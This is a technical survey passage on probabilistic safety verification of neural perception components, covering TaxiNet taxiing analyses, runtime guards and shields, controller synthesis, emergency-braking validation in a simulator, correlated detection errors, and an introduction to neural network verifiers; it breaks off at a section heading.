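Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this method to a real network, TaxiNet, using 11,108 labelled pictures from their industrial partner. They represented the camera, the light, the taxiway surface and all 24 layers of the network with a perception abstraction, a small table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state. Without this table, they would have needed mathematical descriptions of all these parts to calculate TaxiNet's estimate at a given position.

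TaxiNet outputs distances and angles, so they first had to divide these into classes. They split the taxiway into five bands. The centre band extends 1.6 metres to either side of the line, the left and right bands from there to 4.8 metres, and the far left and far right bands from there to 8 metres. A heading counts as straight if it is within about 12 degrees of the line, and left or right otherwise. This makes 15 combinations of position and heading, plus the states in which the aircraft has broken one of its limits. The counts for heading were as follows.

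| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. When the aircraft is heading straight, for example, TaxiNet outputs "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675, and "left" with probability 0.304. The same calculation applies to the table for position.

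| True position | Pictures | Reported correctly | Wrongly reported as centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | – |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

TaxiNet is least accurate in the outer bands, where a mistake is most dangerous, and these bands also have the fewest pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute its better performance near the line to the training data, which came mainly from aircraft following the line.

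The rest of the chain describes the controller and the aircraft. If the reported position is off the line, the controller steers towards it, unless the reported heading already points back to the line, in which case it goes straight on. If the reported position is central but the heading is not straight, the controller straightens the aircraft. Each command moves the aircraft by fixed rules. For example, a right turn from a straight heading shifts it one band to the right and leaves it pointing right. Going straight on then shifts it another band, and turning right again breaks the 35-degree heading limit.

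Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute two probabilities for this chain. The first, written P=? [F cte = −1] in PRISM's notation, is the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. The second is the probability that it eventually exceeds the heading limit. A constant N sets the length of the run.

### Two wrong turns

The published tables are small enough to follow part of the calculation by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. It should go straight on, but the controller will turn right if TaxiNet reports a central position and a left heading. It will also turn right if TaxiNet reports a position left of the line and a heading that is straight or left. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the errors in position and heading as independent, so their probabilities multiply:

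P(wrong right turn) = 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266

The aircraft is now in the right band and pointing right. A second right turn requires TaxiNet to report the centre band and a left heading, or else to place the aircraft left of the line, which is very rare:

P(second wrong right turn) = 0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.037

The product is 0.0098, so about 1 percent of aircraft break the heading limit in this way within two moves. The mirror-image route starts with a wrong left turn, which has probability 0.12, but it adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the total because TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left-pointing pictures as right-pointing.

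Adding a third move raises the probability of breaking the heading limit to about 1.7 percent. The aircraft can now also leave the taxiway, with a probability of about 0.9 percent. Nearly all of this probability comes from one mistaken right turn followed by two commands to go straight.

These percentages can't be compared with the FAA's limits per flight hour, because a move in the chain has no fixed duration. The chain is also coarse, since an aircraft can get from the centre line to the grass in three moves. The percentages are more useful for showing which mistakes matter. Mistaking a right heading for a left one is much rarer than mistaking a straight heading for a left one, but it turns a recoverable wrong turn into a failure.

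The result also depends on the assumption that errors in position and heading are independent. If TaxiNet tends to get both wrong on the same pictures, the true probabilities could be higher or lower than these products. Păsăreanu and colleagues made the assumption to keep the chain simple, and note that a single table covering both would be more precise.

### The guard

They also analysed a version of the system with a runtime monitor, which they call a guard. It checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany wrong answers. A program called Prophecy had found these patterns by comparing TaxiNet's neuron values on a separate set of 5,554 pictures, counting an answer as wrong if it was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern, made up of eight conditions on individual neurons, fitted 755 of the pictures, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them.

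In operation, the system discards any picture that fits one of the selected patterns and takes another. After ten discarded pictures in a row, it goes to a fail-safe state. Of the 11,108 pictures, 9,125 (82.1 percent) pass this guard. On these, TaxiNet's accuracy is 76 percent for heading and 66 percent for position, compared with 70 and 62 percent on all pictures.

This modest gain in accuracy makes a larger difference to the worked example. The probability of a wrong right turn at the start falls only from 0.266 to about 0.24. The probability of a second one falls from 0.037 to 0.018, mainly because TaxiNet now mistakes a right heading for a left one on 5 percent of pictures instead of 11 percent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.4 percent, less than half the earlier figure.

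The estimate of how often the guard makes the aircraft give up is less trustworthy, because it assumes that failures are independent. If 17.9 percent of pictures fail, that assumption gives ten failures in a row a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, so the aircraft would almost never give up. But glare can persist, so if low sun spoils one picture, it will probably spoil the next nine. If the aircraft spends one minute in a thousand in such glare, the probability of giving up at a given moment is near 1 in 1,000. These extra stops mainly reduce reliability, as long as it is safe to stop on the taxiway.

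The chain also uses the same pass rate in every state, although 95 percent of left-pointing pictures pass and only 79 percent of straight ones do. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

### Confidence intervals for three moves

Every probability in the tables is an estimate from a limited number of pictures. For example, TaxiNet classified a right heading as a left one on 211 of 1,972 pictures, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.09 to 0.12. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the program FACT to calculate how much this uncertainty affects the failure probability. FACT treats each table entry as an unknown, derives a formula for the failure probability, and searches for the lowest and highest values consistent with the counts.

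This is far harder than calculating a single number. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a chain with N = 30, whereas FACT could not handle chains beyond N = 4 within two hours. The aircraft moves only while its step counter is below N, so N = 4 means three moves.

To compute these intervals, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out every kind of mistake that never occurred in the data, though such mistakes might still be possible. TaxiNet never reported any of the 398 far-left pictures as right of the line, but even if it made this mistake on 0.75 percent of such pictures, it would have about a 5 percent chance of not making it in 398 tries. FACT could handle the omitted entries in only one case, the heading limit at N = 3 without the guard, and including them there barely changed the interval.

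However narrow they are, the intervals leave out the possibility that these are the wrong pictures.

### Bright light and darkness

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly on 91 percent of the bright pictures but only 54 percent of the dark ones.

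The kind of mistake also changed with the light. Watson and colleagues tabulated position and heading together, so they did not need to assume that errors in the two are independent. In bright light, TaxiNet correctly classified a centred, straight aircraft on 964 pictures and reported it as centred but pointing left on 44. In the dark, it was correct on 499 and made this mistake on 621. The mistake causes most of the incorrect right turns in the worked example, so the probability of 0.266 is a mixture of a low rate by day and a very high one by night.

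Watson and colleagues built a separate chain for each condition. They call a fixed period in one condition a scenario, and each scenario lasted 20 moves. They calculated the probability that the aircraft breaks either limit during two scenarios in a row, for three descriptions of how it starts. In the first, the nominal start, the aircraft is centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. In the second it is in one of the three middle bands, and in the third it is in the far right band, both with probability at least 0.9 and with any heading. Each result is for the worst start that fits the description.

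| Light in the two scenarios | Nominal start | Middle bands | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| All pictures pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The last row shows what the analysis would have found without the split. That analysis in effect picks the light at random again at every move. The midpoint between 0.030 and 0.551 is 0.29, so the pooled figure of 0.307 would be roughly right as an average for a fleet that taxis half the time in each kind of light. But it would be wrong for nearly every trip, ten times too high by day and far too low by night. It would also hide the simplest remedy, using the system only in good light.

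The bright figure overstates the risk to an aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight, because the nominal start leaves up to 10 percent of the probability for other positions. From the worst position in bright light, the error probability is at least 0.215, and a tenth of this accounts for at least 0.02 of the 0.030. An aircraft that starts centred and straight therefore fails with a probability of about 1 percent or less. In the dark, the same reasoning gives a probability between 50 and 54 percent, so the contrast between day and night is even larger than in the table.

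### When nobody knows the order of conditions

An aircraft may pass from sun into shade and back again many times. To avoid analysing each sequence from scratch, Watson and colleagues summarise every scenario once, in two sets of numbers. For each starting state s, b(s) is the probability of an error during the scenario, and A(s, s′) is the probability of ending in state s′ without one. If scenario 1 comes before scenario 2, the probability of an error in either is

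b₁(s) + Σ A₁(s, s′) · b₂(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′ in which scenario 1 can end. Longer sequences only require more multiplication. The summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds to compute, while PRISM took 482 seconds on a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

They also found a rule for sequences whose order and length nobody knows in advance. The rule needs a condition on the start, called φ, with two features. From any start that satisfies φ, every scenario must have an error probability of at most ε. If no error occurs, the state of the aircraft at the end must satisfy φ again. The same reasoning then applies to the next scenario, whichever it is, so the probability of an error in k scenarios is at most

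1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Watson and colleagues give an example with two states and a single scenario. An error occurs with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. Let φ be the condition that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst starting distribution that satisfies φ puts probability 0.7 on state 1 and 0.3 on state 2, which gives an error probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Watson and colleagues give 0.15, which is too low. In this example, both states always have probability below 0.7 after a run without an error, so φ holds again, and the probability of an error within k repetitions is at most 1 − 0.83ᵏ.

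For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they found a suitable φ with ε = 0.306. The bound is 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.97 for ten, which is high enough to rule the system out but of little other use. The bound doesn't cover every nominal start. The worst one has an error probability of 0.551 in two dark scenarios, above the bound of 0.52, so it cannot satisfy φ. In bright light alone, a stricter condition on the start gives ε = 0.01, and the bound for ten scenarios is about 10 percent.

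Watson and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated model racing car that senses the track by laser, using straights, left turns and right turns as the scenarios. The car never failed on straights. With a nominal start, it failed with probability 0.069 on four right turns and 0.338 on four left turns. They suggest that a designer might accept the car for a clockwise track but not for an anticlockwise one. They warn against taking the error probabilities too literally, because both system models are very simplified. The comparisons between conditions are probably sounder, since each pair of chains has the same simplifications.

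### Choosing the controller as well

The TaxiNet study took the controller as given, but it grew out of DeepDECS, a method that also designs the controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates DeepDECS on a simulated robot that carries goods between waypoints and must avoid another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot either waits or goes.

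DeepDECS uses a separate confusion matrix for each result of a runtime check. One check passes if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. The counts below come from 49,000 simulated situations.

| Check | Collision course: alarm | Collision course: no alarm | Clear path: alarm | Clear path: no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2,302 | 180 | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Fails | 2,786 | 353 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

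When the path is clear, the network gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the cases that pass the check and 50 percent of those that fail it, and a controller can use this difference. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the other machine is nearby with probability 0.8 and that, if it is, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A robot that never waits therefore collides on 20 percent of its trips to the next waypoint. If it waits and looks again after every alarm, the counts in the table imply that it collides on 2.8 percent of trips and waits 0.46 times per trip on average. If it also waits whenever the check fails, it collides on 1.2 percent of trips and waits 0.81 times.

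DeepDECS searches for the best compromises of this kind. For the robot, it varied four waiting probabilities, one for each combination of alarm and check result, between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 14,641 possible controllers. PRISM calculated the collision probability and travel time of each, and DeepDECS discarded those with less than a 90 percent chance of avoiding a collision. It kept each remaining controller that no other beat on both measures. Two runtime checks gave better compromises than one, and one was better than none. Calinescu and colleagues also found the method workable for a system that alerts inattentive drivers, using data from people in a driving simulator.

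They also prove that an additional check can never make the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore a useless check. Even a check that is always wrong is helpful, because the controller can invert its result. The proof assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. In practice, each additional check doubles the number of confusion matrices, which leaves fewer examples for each matrix and makes its entries less certain.

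DeepDECS designs the controller before the robot is in use. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends it to produce a new controller during operation when engineers update the network.

### Intervals in place of single probabilities

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the uncertainty in the table while the aircraft is moving. A program called a shield checks each command before the aircraft carries it out. The shield cannot observe the true position, so it calculates the probability of each position from the reports and commands so far. It blocks any command whose probability of being safe is below a chosen threshold.

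The shield gives each entry in the table an interval, and it allows a command only if the probability that the command is safe reaches the threshold for every set of values within the intervals. In one example, there are two possible states, and a command is safe only in state 1. Before the network's next report, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. After the report, the probability of state 1 is between 0.54 and 0.87. With a threshold of 0.6, the shield blocks the command, although a calculation with the middle values would have allowed it.

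In simulated TaxiNet runs of 20 moves, 35.5 percent failed when the shield used single probabilities, and another 15.5 percent got stuck because the shield had blocked every command. When it used intervals, 25.5 percent failed and 21.5 percent got stuck. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so the reduction in failures is only about twice the difference that chance would typically produce. With a simpler shield that considered only the latest report, 8.5 percent of runs failed and all the others got stuck.

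Scarbro and Mangal prove a lower bound on the probability of safety under their shield, but the bound shrinks with every move. At a threshold of 0.95, the bound for 20 moves in the TaxiNet chain is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. It holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals.

Other papers change or replace the table of measured error rates. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the network reports a set of possible states, and the table gives the probability of each set. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) derives an abstraction with statistical guarantees for systems whose positions vary continuously. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the table with a generative model of the sensor.

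### Access, data and memory

The great practical advantage of a perception abstraction is that its size does not depend on the size of the network. TaxiNet's two tables have 34 entries between them, and a network a thousand times larger would need no more. Engineers also do not need to see inside the network, since they only have to run it on labelled pictures, so they can analyse a component whose supplier keeps the design secret. (The TaxiNet guard is an exception, because it uses the values of the neurons.)

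The size of the table depends instead on how finely the engineers describe the world. A joint table for TaxiNet's 15 combinations of position and heading has 225 entries. If the engineers also distinguished four kinds of weather and three speeds, they would have 180 states and need enough pictures of each. They would probably have the fewest pictures of the states near the edge, as they did for TaxiNet. With broad classes, though, the table treats an aircraft 1.7 metres from the line like one at 4.7 metres, even if the network makes different mistakes at those two distances.

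The pictures also have to be representative, independent samples of what the camera will see in use. Consecutive frames of a video are not independent, so 11,108 frames may contain much less information than 11,108 separate pictures. The method also assumes no distribution shift, of which Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds. A new controller may take the aircraft to some positions more often, but this does no harm because each row of the table covers one position. A change in what the camera sees from a given position makes the table wrong. If engineers had collected pictures only by day, they would have calculated a failure probability of about 3 percent for TaxiNet, and the result would not have shown that the probability at night was 55 percent.

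The remaining assumption is that errors depend only on the present state, an assumption that lasting glare broke in the toy chain. Watson and colleagues relax it a little by keeping the light the same for 20 moves, but within each scenario one mistake still does not make the next more likely. Suppose that, because of glare or worn paint, the network repeats its mistake about the heading half the time after a wrong right turn, instead of 11 percent of the time. The second wrong turn then has a probability of about 0.17 instead of 0.037, and the probability of breaking the heading limit in this way within two moves rises from 1 percent to about 4.5 percent. The confusion matrix could be the same in both cases, because it does not record the order of the mistakes.

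## Checking the model's predictions against the running system

One way to test a calculated failure probability is to run the system many times and count how often it fails. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. When the system model used a single measured detection rate for each distance, the prediction was wrong every time. Wider, deliberately cautious predictions were consistent with the simulation results, but they depend on an unproved assumption.

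### Emergency braking in a simulator

The car drives towards a stationary red Toyota Prius in CARLA, a driving simulator. At each step, a version of the object-detection network YOLO11 reports whether the Prius is there. If it reports the Prius, the controller calculates the time to collision and the stopping distance, then selects no braking, light braking or full braking. If it reports nothing, the car does not brake. The car must stop more than 5 metres short of the Prius.

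Cleaveland and colleagues made two separate sets of 500 runs. In the first set, the car approached at a steady 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away. These runs produced 181,000 pairs of a distance and the network's answer, and the detection rates in the system model came from this data. In the second set, the braking system was active and the car started 50 metres from the Prius at 20 metres per second. To stop within 45 metres from that speed, a car must brake at an average of 4.4 m/s² from the first moment, so it can't miss many detections and still stop in time. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the crash probability.

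They then calculated the same probability from system models that divide the distance into bins, and varied the width of the bins.

| How the system model describes detection | Did the predicted range contain the observed interval? |
|---|---|
| One measured rate per bin | Never |
| A confidence interval per bin | Only with narrow bins |
| A fitted curve with its own confidence interval | Not with narrow bins |
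| A confidence interval per bin, widened | At every width tried |

The first method, which follows work by Badithela and colleagues, also predicts a range, because the rest of the model has to allow for every position the car might have within a discrete state.

The comparison supports the widened intervals, but it covers only one obstacle, one starting speed and one starting distance. It also worked only because the car crashed often. If a car crashed once in 1,000 runs, the probability of seeing no crash in 500 runs would be 0.61, and that result would not distinguish it from a car a thousand times safer.

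### Building the intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues first sort the data points into bins by distance. For each bin they calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, a conservative confidence interval for an unknown proportion. Suppose the network detected the obstacle in k of the n pictures in a bin, and the interval may miss the true detection rate with probability at most α. Its lower end is the detection rate at which k or more detections would have probability α/2, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. With 90 detections in 100 pictures and α = 0.05, the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.95.

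The system model relies on all its intervals being right at once. If each of 40 bins had a 95 percent confidence interval, about two intervals would be wrong on average. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. Giving each interval 99.875 percent confidence, an error probability of 0.05/40 = 0.00125, therefore ensures at least 95 percent confidence in all 40 together. This makes the intervals only about 1.6 times as wide.

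The interval still describes only the average detection rate in a bin, and the rate changes with distance. So Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the whole data set. They then extend each bin's interval at both ends by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin.

They also tested the method on an artificial detector whose true detection rate at distance x, in metres, was 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))), which is 0.95 at 5 metres and 0.5 at 35 metres. In a 5-metre bin centred on 35 metres, the rate falls from 0.56 to 0.44, so the method widens an interval by 0.12 at each end, for example from 0.48–0.52 to 0.36–0.64. A 10-metre bin would add about 0.24 at each end and a 1-metre bin only 0.025. However, narrower bins each contain fewer pictures and give the model checker more states to work through.

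Again the widened predictions contained the true value at every bin width, even with only 70 percent of the widening. Predicting directly from the fitted curve worked almost perfectly here because the true rate was itself a logistic curve. In CARLA, the same method failed with narrow bins.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true probability of safety lies within the calculated range. The proof requires a conservative description of the car's motion. It also assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. They report that this assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theoretical study to future work.

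The assumption can fail because a logistic curve only rises or only falls. Suppose a network detects a car 95 percent of the time in a 5-metre bin, except in one metre where reflections reduce the rate to 20 percent. The average is 80 percent, and the fitted curve may be almost flat across the bin. More pictures would narrow the interval around 80 percent, so the model would exclude that metre's true rate of 20 percent with growing confidence.

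The confidence intervals are also valid only if the pictures are independent. A car moving at 6 metres per second crosses a 5-metre bin in less than a second, so the roughly 4,300 pictures in each bin include eight or nine near-duplicates from every run. If the network always gave the same answer within a run, the bin would in effect contain 500 observations, and the interval should be nearly three times as wide.

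### Testing whether a new environment fits

Cleaveland and colleagues measured the detection rates and counted the crashes in the same simulator. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues test whether a system model built in one environment still applies in another. Engineers would run this test on collected data before deployment, whereas detectors of unfamiliar inputs run during operation.

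The method divides the possible states into tiles and builds an interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile. For each tile, it then starts with a prior that treats all combinations of these probabilities as equally likely, and updates it with counts from the new environment. The result is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts plus one. The tile's score is the fraction of random draws from this distribution that fall within the original intervals.

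For example, suppose a tile has only two possible estimates, right and wrong, and the old interval for the probability of a wrong one is 5 to 15 percent. If 20 of 200 new estimates are wrong, the score is about 0.97. It falls to about 0.46 with 30 wrong estimates and to practically zero with 60.

Peper and colleagues tried this on an artificial task in which an agent has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barricade. The agent knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of where the waypoint is. They built the system model from 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles, then collected 1,000 runs in each test environment. In the shifted environments, they added a constant error to the estimates.

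| Environment | Added error | Runs that succeeded | Median score of the tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four data sets | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shifted, ten data sets | 2.45 to 3.00 | from 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 |

The separation is perfect, but these were easy cases. The system model predicted a success probability between 0.58 and 1.00, and Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its observed success rate was clearly outside that range. They excluded smaller shifts because they could not label them conclusively. The experiment therefore does not show whether the test would detect a change that reduced the success rate from 100 to 80 percent.

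The method's final guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the new environment fits the system model, and that if it fits, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. If 1 − γ is 0.78 and 1 − β is 0.58, someone who treats the confidence as an ordinary probability can multiply the two and conclude that the system succeeds with probability at least 0.45, even assuming it always fails when the model doesn't fit.

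The median score cannot replace 1 − γ in this calculation, because the theorem requires every tile to fit at once. If each of 576 tiles fitted independently with probability 0.78, the probability that all did would be about 10⁻⁶². Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data made the lowest score unreliable, and the median does separate the environments in their experiment. It is better as a warning signal than as the confidence in a safety guarantee. The original intervals have a similar problem. The published algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, so 95 percent confidence in each tile does not give 95 percent confidence in the whole model.

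The two probabilities also trade off against each other. Wider intervals make a new environment more likely to fit the model, but they reduce the success probability that the model checker can guarantee.

The guaranteed probability of success can depend more on the model's resolution than on the system, so a low figure may mean only that the model is coarse. In one comparison, the guaranteed probability was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide, 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide, and 0.9998 with tiles 0.5 units wide. The models covered every transition seen in the real runs, but allowed roughly five times as many as occurred.

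### Errors that last from frame to frame

Like the TaxiNet chains, these system models do not track earlier errors. Suppose a network misses a car in 10 percent of frames (single pictures or laser scans), and a crash requires ten misses in a row, or one second at ten frames per second. The probability of ten straight misses starting at a given frame depends almost entirely on how often one miss follows another.

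| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 26 |

The overall miss rate is 10 percent in all three cases.

Intervals give some protection because the model checker can use the worst value in the interval at every step, but this protection is limited. If the interval for the miss rate runs from 5 to 20 percent, the modelled probability of ten misses in a row can be as high as 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. This is about a thousand times the figure for independent misses, but still far below 1 in 26.

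Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated such a risk for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their network detects vehicles in laser scans at ten frames a second, and a tracking program drops a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, five more misses interrupt the braking for long enough to cause a crash. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, so a crash needs at least 14 misses in 55. On 1,479 frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings from Karlsruhe, the network missed the vehicle ahead 5.2 percent of the time. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7 percent to allow for sampling error, and calculated that the probability of a crash per approach is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ if the misses are independent. A later paper, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), uses the same thresholds of nine and five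 misses for a two-dimensional object detector.

Salay and colleagues point out that a network that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, so these misses are not independent. If the network never detected one car in 1,000, its average miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the probability of 14 misses would be at least 1 in 1,000, nearly ninety times the calculated bound. They suggest using a different formula for each cause of error, because errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, while a car surface that reflects the laser badly stays the same.

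Evidence from real recordings is mostly indirect. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) state that detections at nearby times are highly correlated, and show a distant dark car in KITTI that their detector misses for three frames and then detects again. If a tracker initially assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the car being there, and treats each miss as an independent event of probability 0.05, that probability falls to 11 percent after three misses. With a model in which cars can become temporarily undetectable, it falls only to 87.5 percent. The example uses assumed inputs, but Motro and Ghosh also tested trackers on ten recorded scenes with 281 vehicles. They used a standard score that starts at 100 and deducts points for missed vehicles, false alarms and confusions between vehicles.

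| Detector | Tracker with both kinds of lasting error | Without lasting misses | Without lasting false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN (laser) | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| VoxelJones (laser, lightweight) | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| MonoGRNet (camera) with sparse laser data | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Allowing for lasting false alarms improved the score by 5 to 14 points, which is good evidence that false alarms persist on real roads. Allowing for lasting misses helped much less. One likely reason is that the tracker already accounted separately for vehicles hidden behind other objects, and such vehicles are an obvious source of lasting misses.

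### System models with memory

The simplest remedy is to add the network's recent success or failure to the state. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", in a driving simulator where a car followed another vehicle to a red light. They varied the overall detection rate and the average time before the state changed, up to ten seconds. Raising the detection rate above about 75 percent did not reduce collisions further, and the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

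Brief errors were more harmful in another of their tests. The network detected a pedestrian crossing the road in every frame, but the software sometimes lost track and treated the pedestrian as a new object. When this happened in close to half of the frames, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. A useful system model therefore has to include the kind of memory the driving software relies on.

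Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated the chain from real data in *PEM*. They replayed 1,000 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system. They divided the car's surroundings into zones by direction, distance and how much of each object was visible, and counted how often objects in each zone changed between detected and missed. For zones with little data, they also used data from neighbouring zones. The recordings have correct labels only twice a second, so these chains can represent errors that last for seconds but not the order of errors within half a second.

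Piazzoni and colleagues then ran a simulated car 500 times with each error model. The car came within a metre of a pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs with the camera-only model and in none with the laser-only model. The two models detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera-only model put the pedestrian in the wrong place.

### From the simulator to hardware

None of these studies compared a calculated crash probability with the behaviour of a physical vehicle. Cleaveland and colleagues' predictions matched outcomes in CARLA, where the same software rendered the Prius for both sets of runs. A network may detect a real Prius more or less often than a rendered one, and their comparison would not show this difference.

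Experiments by Talwar and colleagues, cited by Piazzoni and colleagues, give reason to expect a difference between simulation and reality. Perception networks trained and tested on real and synthetic data did not transfer well between the two. Error models estimated from real recordings partly avoid this problem because the simulator no longer has to produce realistic pictures. Innes and colleagues, also cited by Piazzoni and colleagues, argue that realistic pictures are unnecessary if the driving software receives errors with the same distribution as in reality.

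This argument is sound, but the condition is hard to check. The distribution has to include the order of the errors and their dependence on the car's own movements, and the simulator still has to model the brakes and tyres accurately. Piazzoni and colleagues say that properly validating an error model estimated from real data requires physical testing. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors with those in the recordings is easier, but they consider it less effective.

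### What more data can repair

Sampling error is the easiest mismatch to repair, and it can be large. Salay and colleagues had only 67 frames of crowded scenes. The network missed the vehicle ahead in 4.5 percent of them, slightly less often than in uncrowded scenes, but allowing for sampling error in so few frames raised the rate to 11 percent. The bound on the probability of 14 misses was then 2 in 1,000, so crowded scenes, about 4 percent of the data, accounted for almost 90 percent of the calculated risk. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the bound would fall to about 3 in a million.

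More data can also reduce the dependence on a fitted curve if engineers use it to narrow the bins. For a new environment, they need data from that environment. More simulator runs only make the estimate of the simulated crash probability more precise. A hundred times as many braking runs would narrow Cleaveland and colleagues' interval from 8 percentage points to less than 1, but would not reduce the doubt about a real car.

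Analysing lasting errors requires recordings of continuous driving in their original order, and a system model that can represent the error patterns in them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends splitting the data by common cause when failures are not independent, and calculating a separate failure probability for each cause. It adds that the strength of the dependence is hard to estimate because failures are rare. Estimating it is even harder for a good network, which produces fewer long runs of misses to learn from.

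## Proofs about the network itself

Recordings can show how often a network errs, but they never include every picture its camera might take. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs by showing that for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) lies in a set Y. The probability that an input from X violates this property is then zero, whatever the operational profile. Choosing X is hard because engineers have to define it exactly, and the proof gives no information about inputs outside it.

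A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y), or runs out of time.

### Two neurons

Many networks are built from ReLUs, neurons that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny example with one input x and two such neurons:

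h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

(They describe the output as always equal to the input, but this holds only when x is not negative. In general y is the absolute value of x.)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The method that takes the least computation replaces each number with a range and passes the ranges through the network. If x lies in [−1, 1], then h₁ lies in [0, 1], h₂ lies in [0, 1], and y lies in [0, 2]. This range for y is correct but too wide to prove the property, because the ranges don't record that the two neurons are never positive together.

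The remedy is to split the input range in two. If x is in [0, 1], h₂ is zero and y lies in [0, 1]. If x is in [−1, 0], h₁ is zero and y again lies in [0, 1]. The property therefore holds over the whole input range.

Pushing ranges through a network takes little longer than running it, but splitting can take far longer. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them can require 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete by turning logical formulas into networks. For example, the clause "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 if none is. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve a class of logical puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. Practical verifiers calculate ranges first and split only where the ranges are too wide.

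### Collision avoidance in 2017

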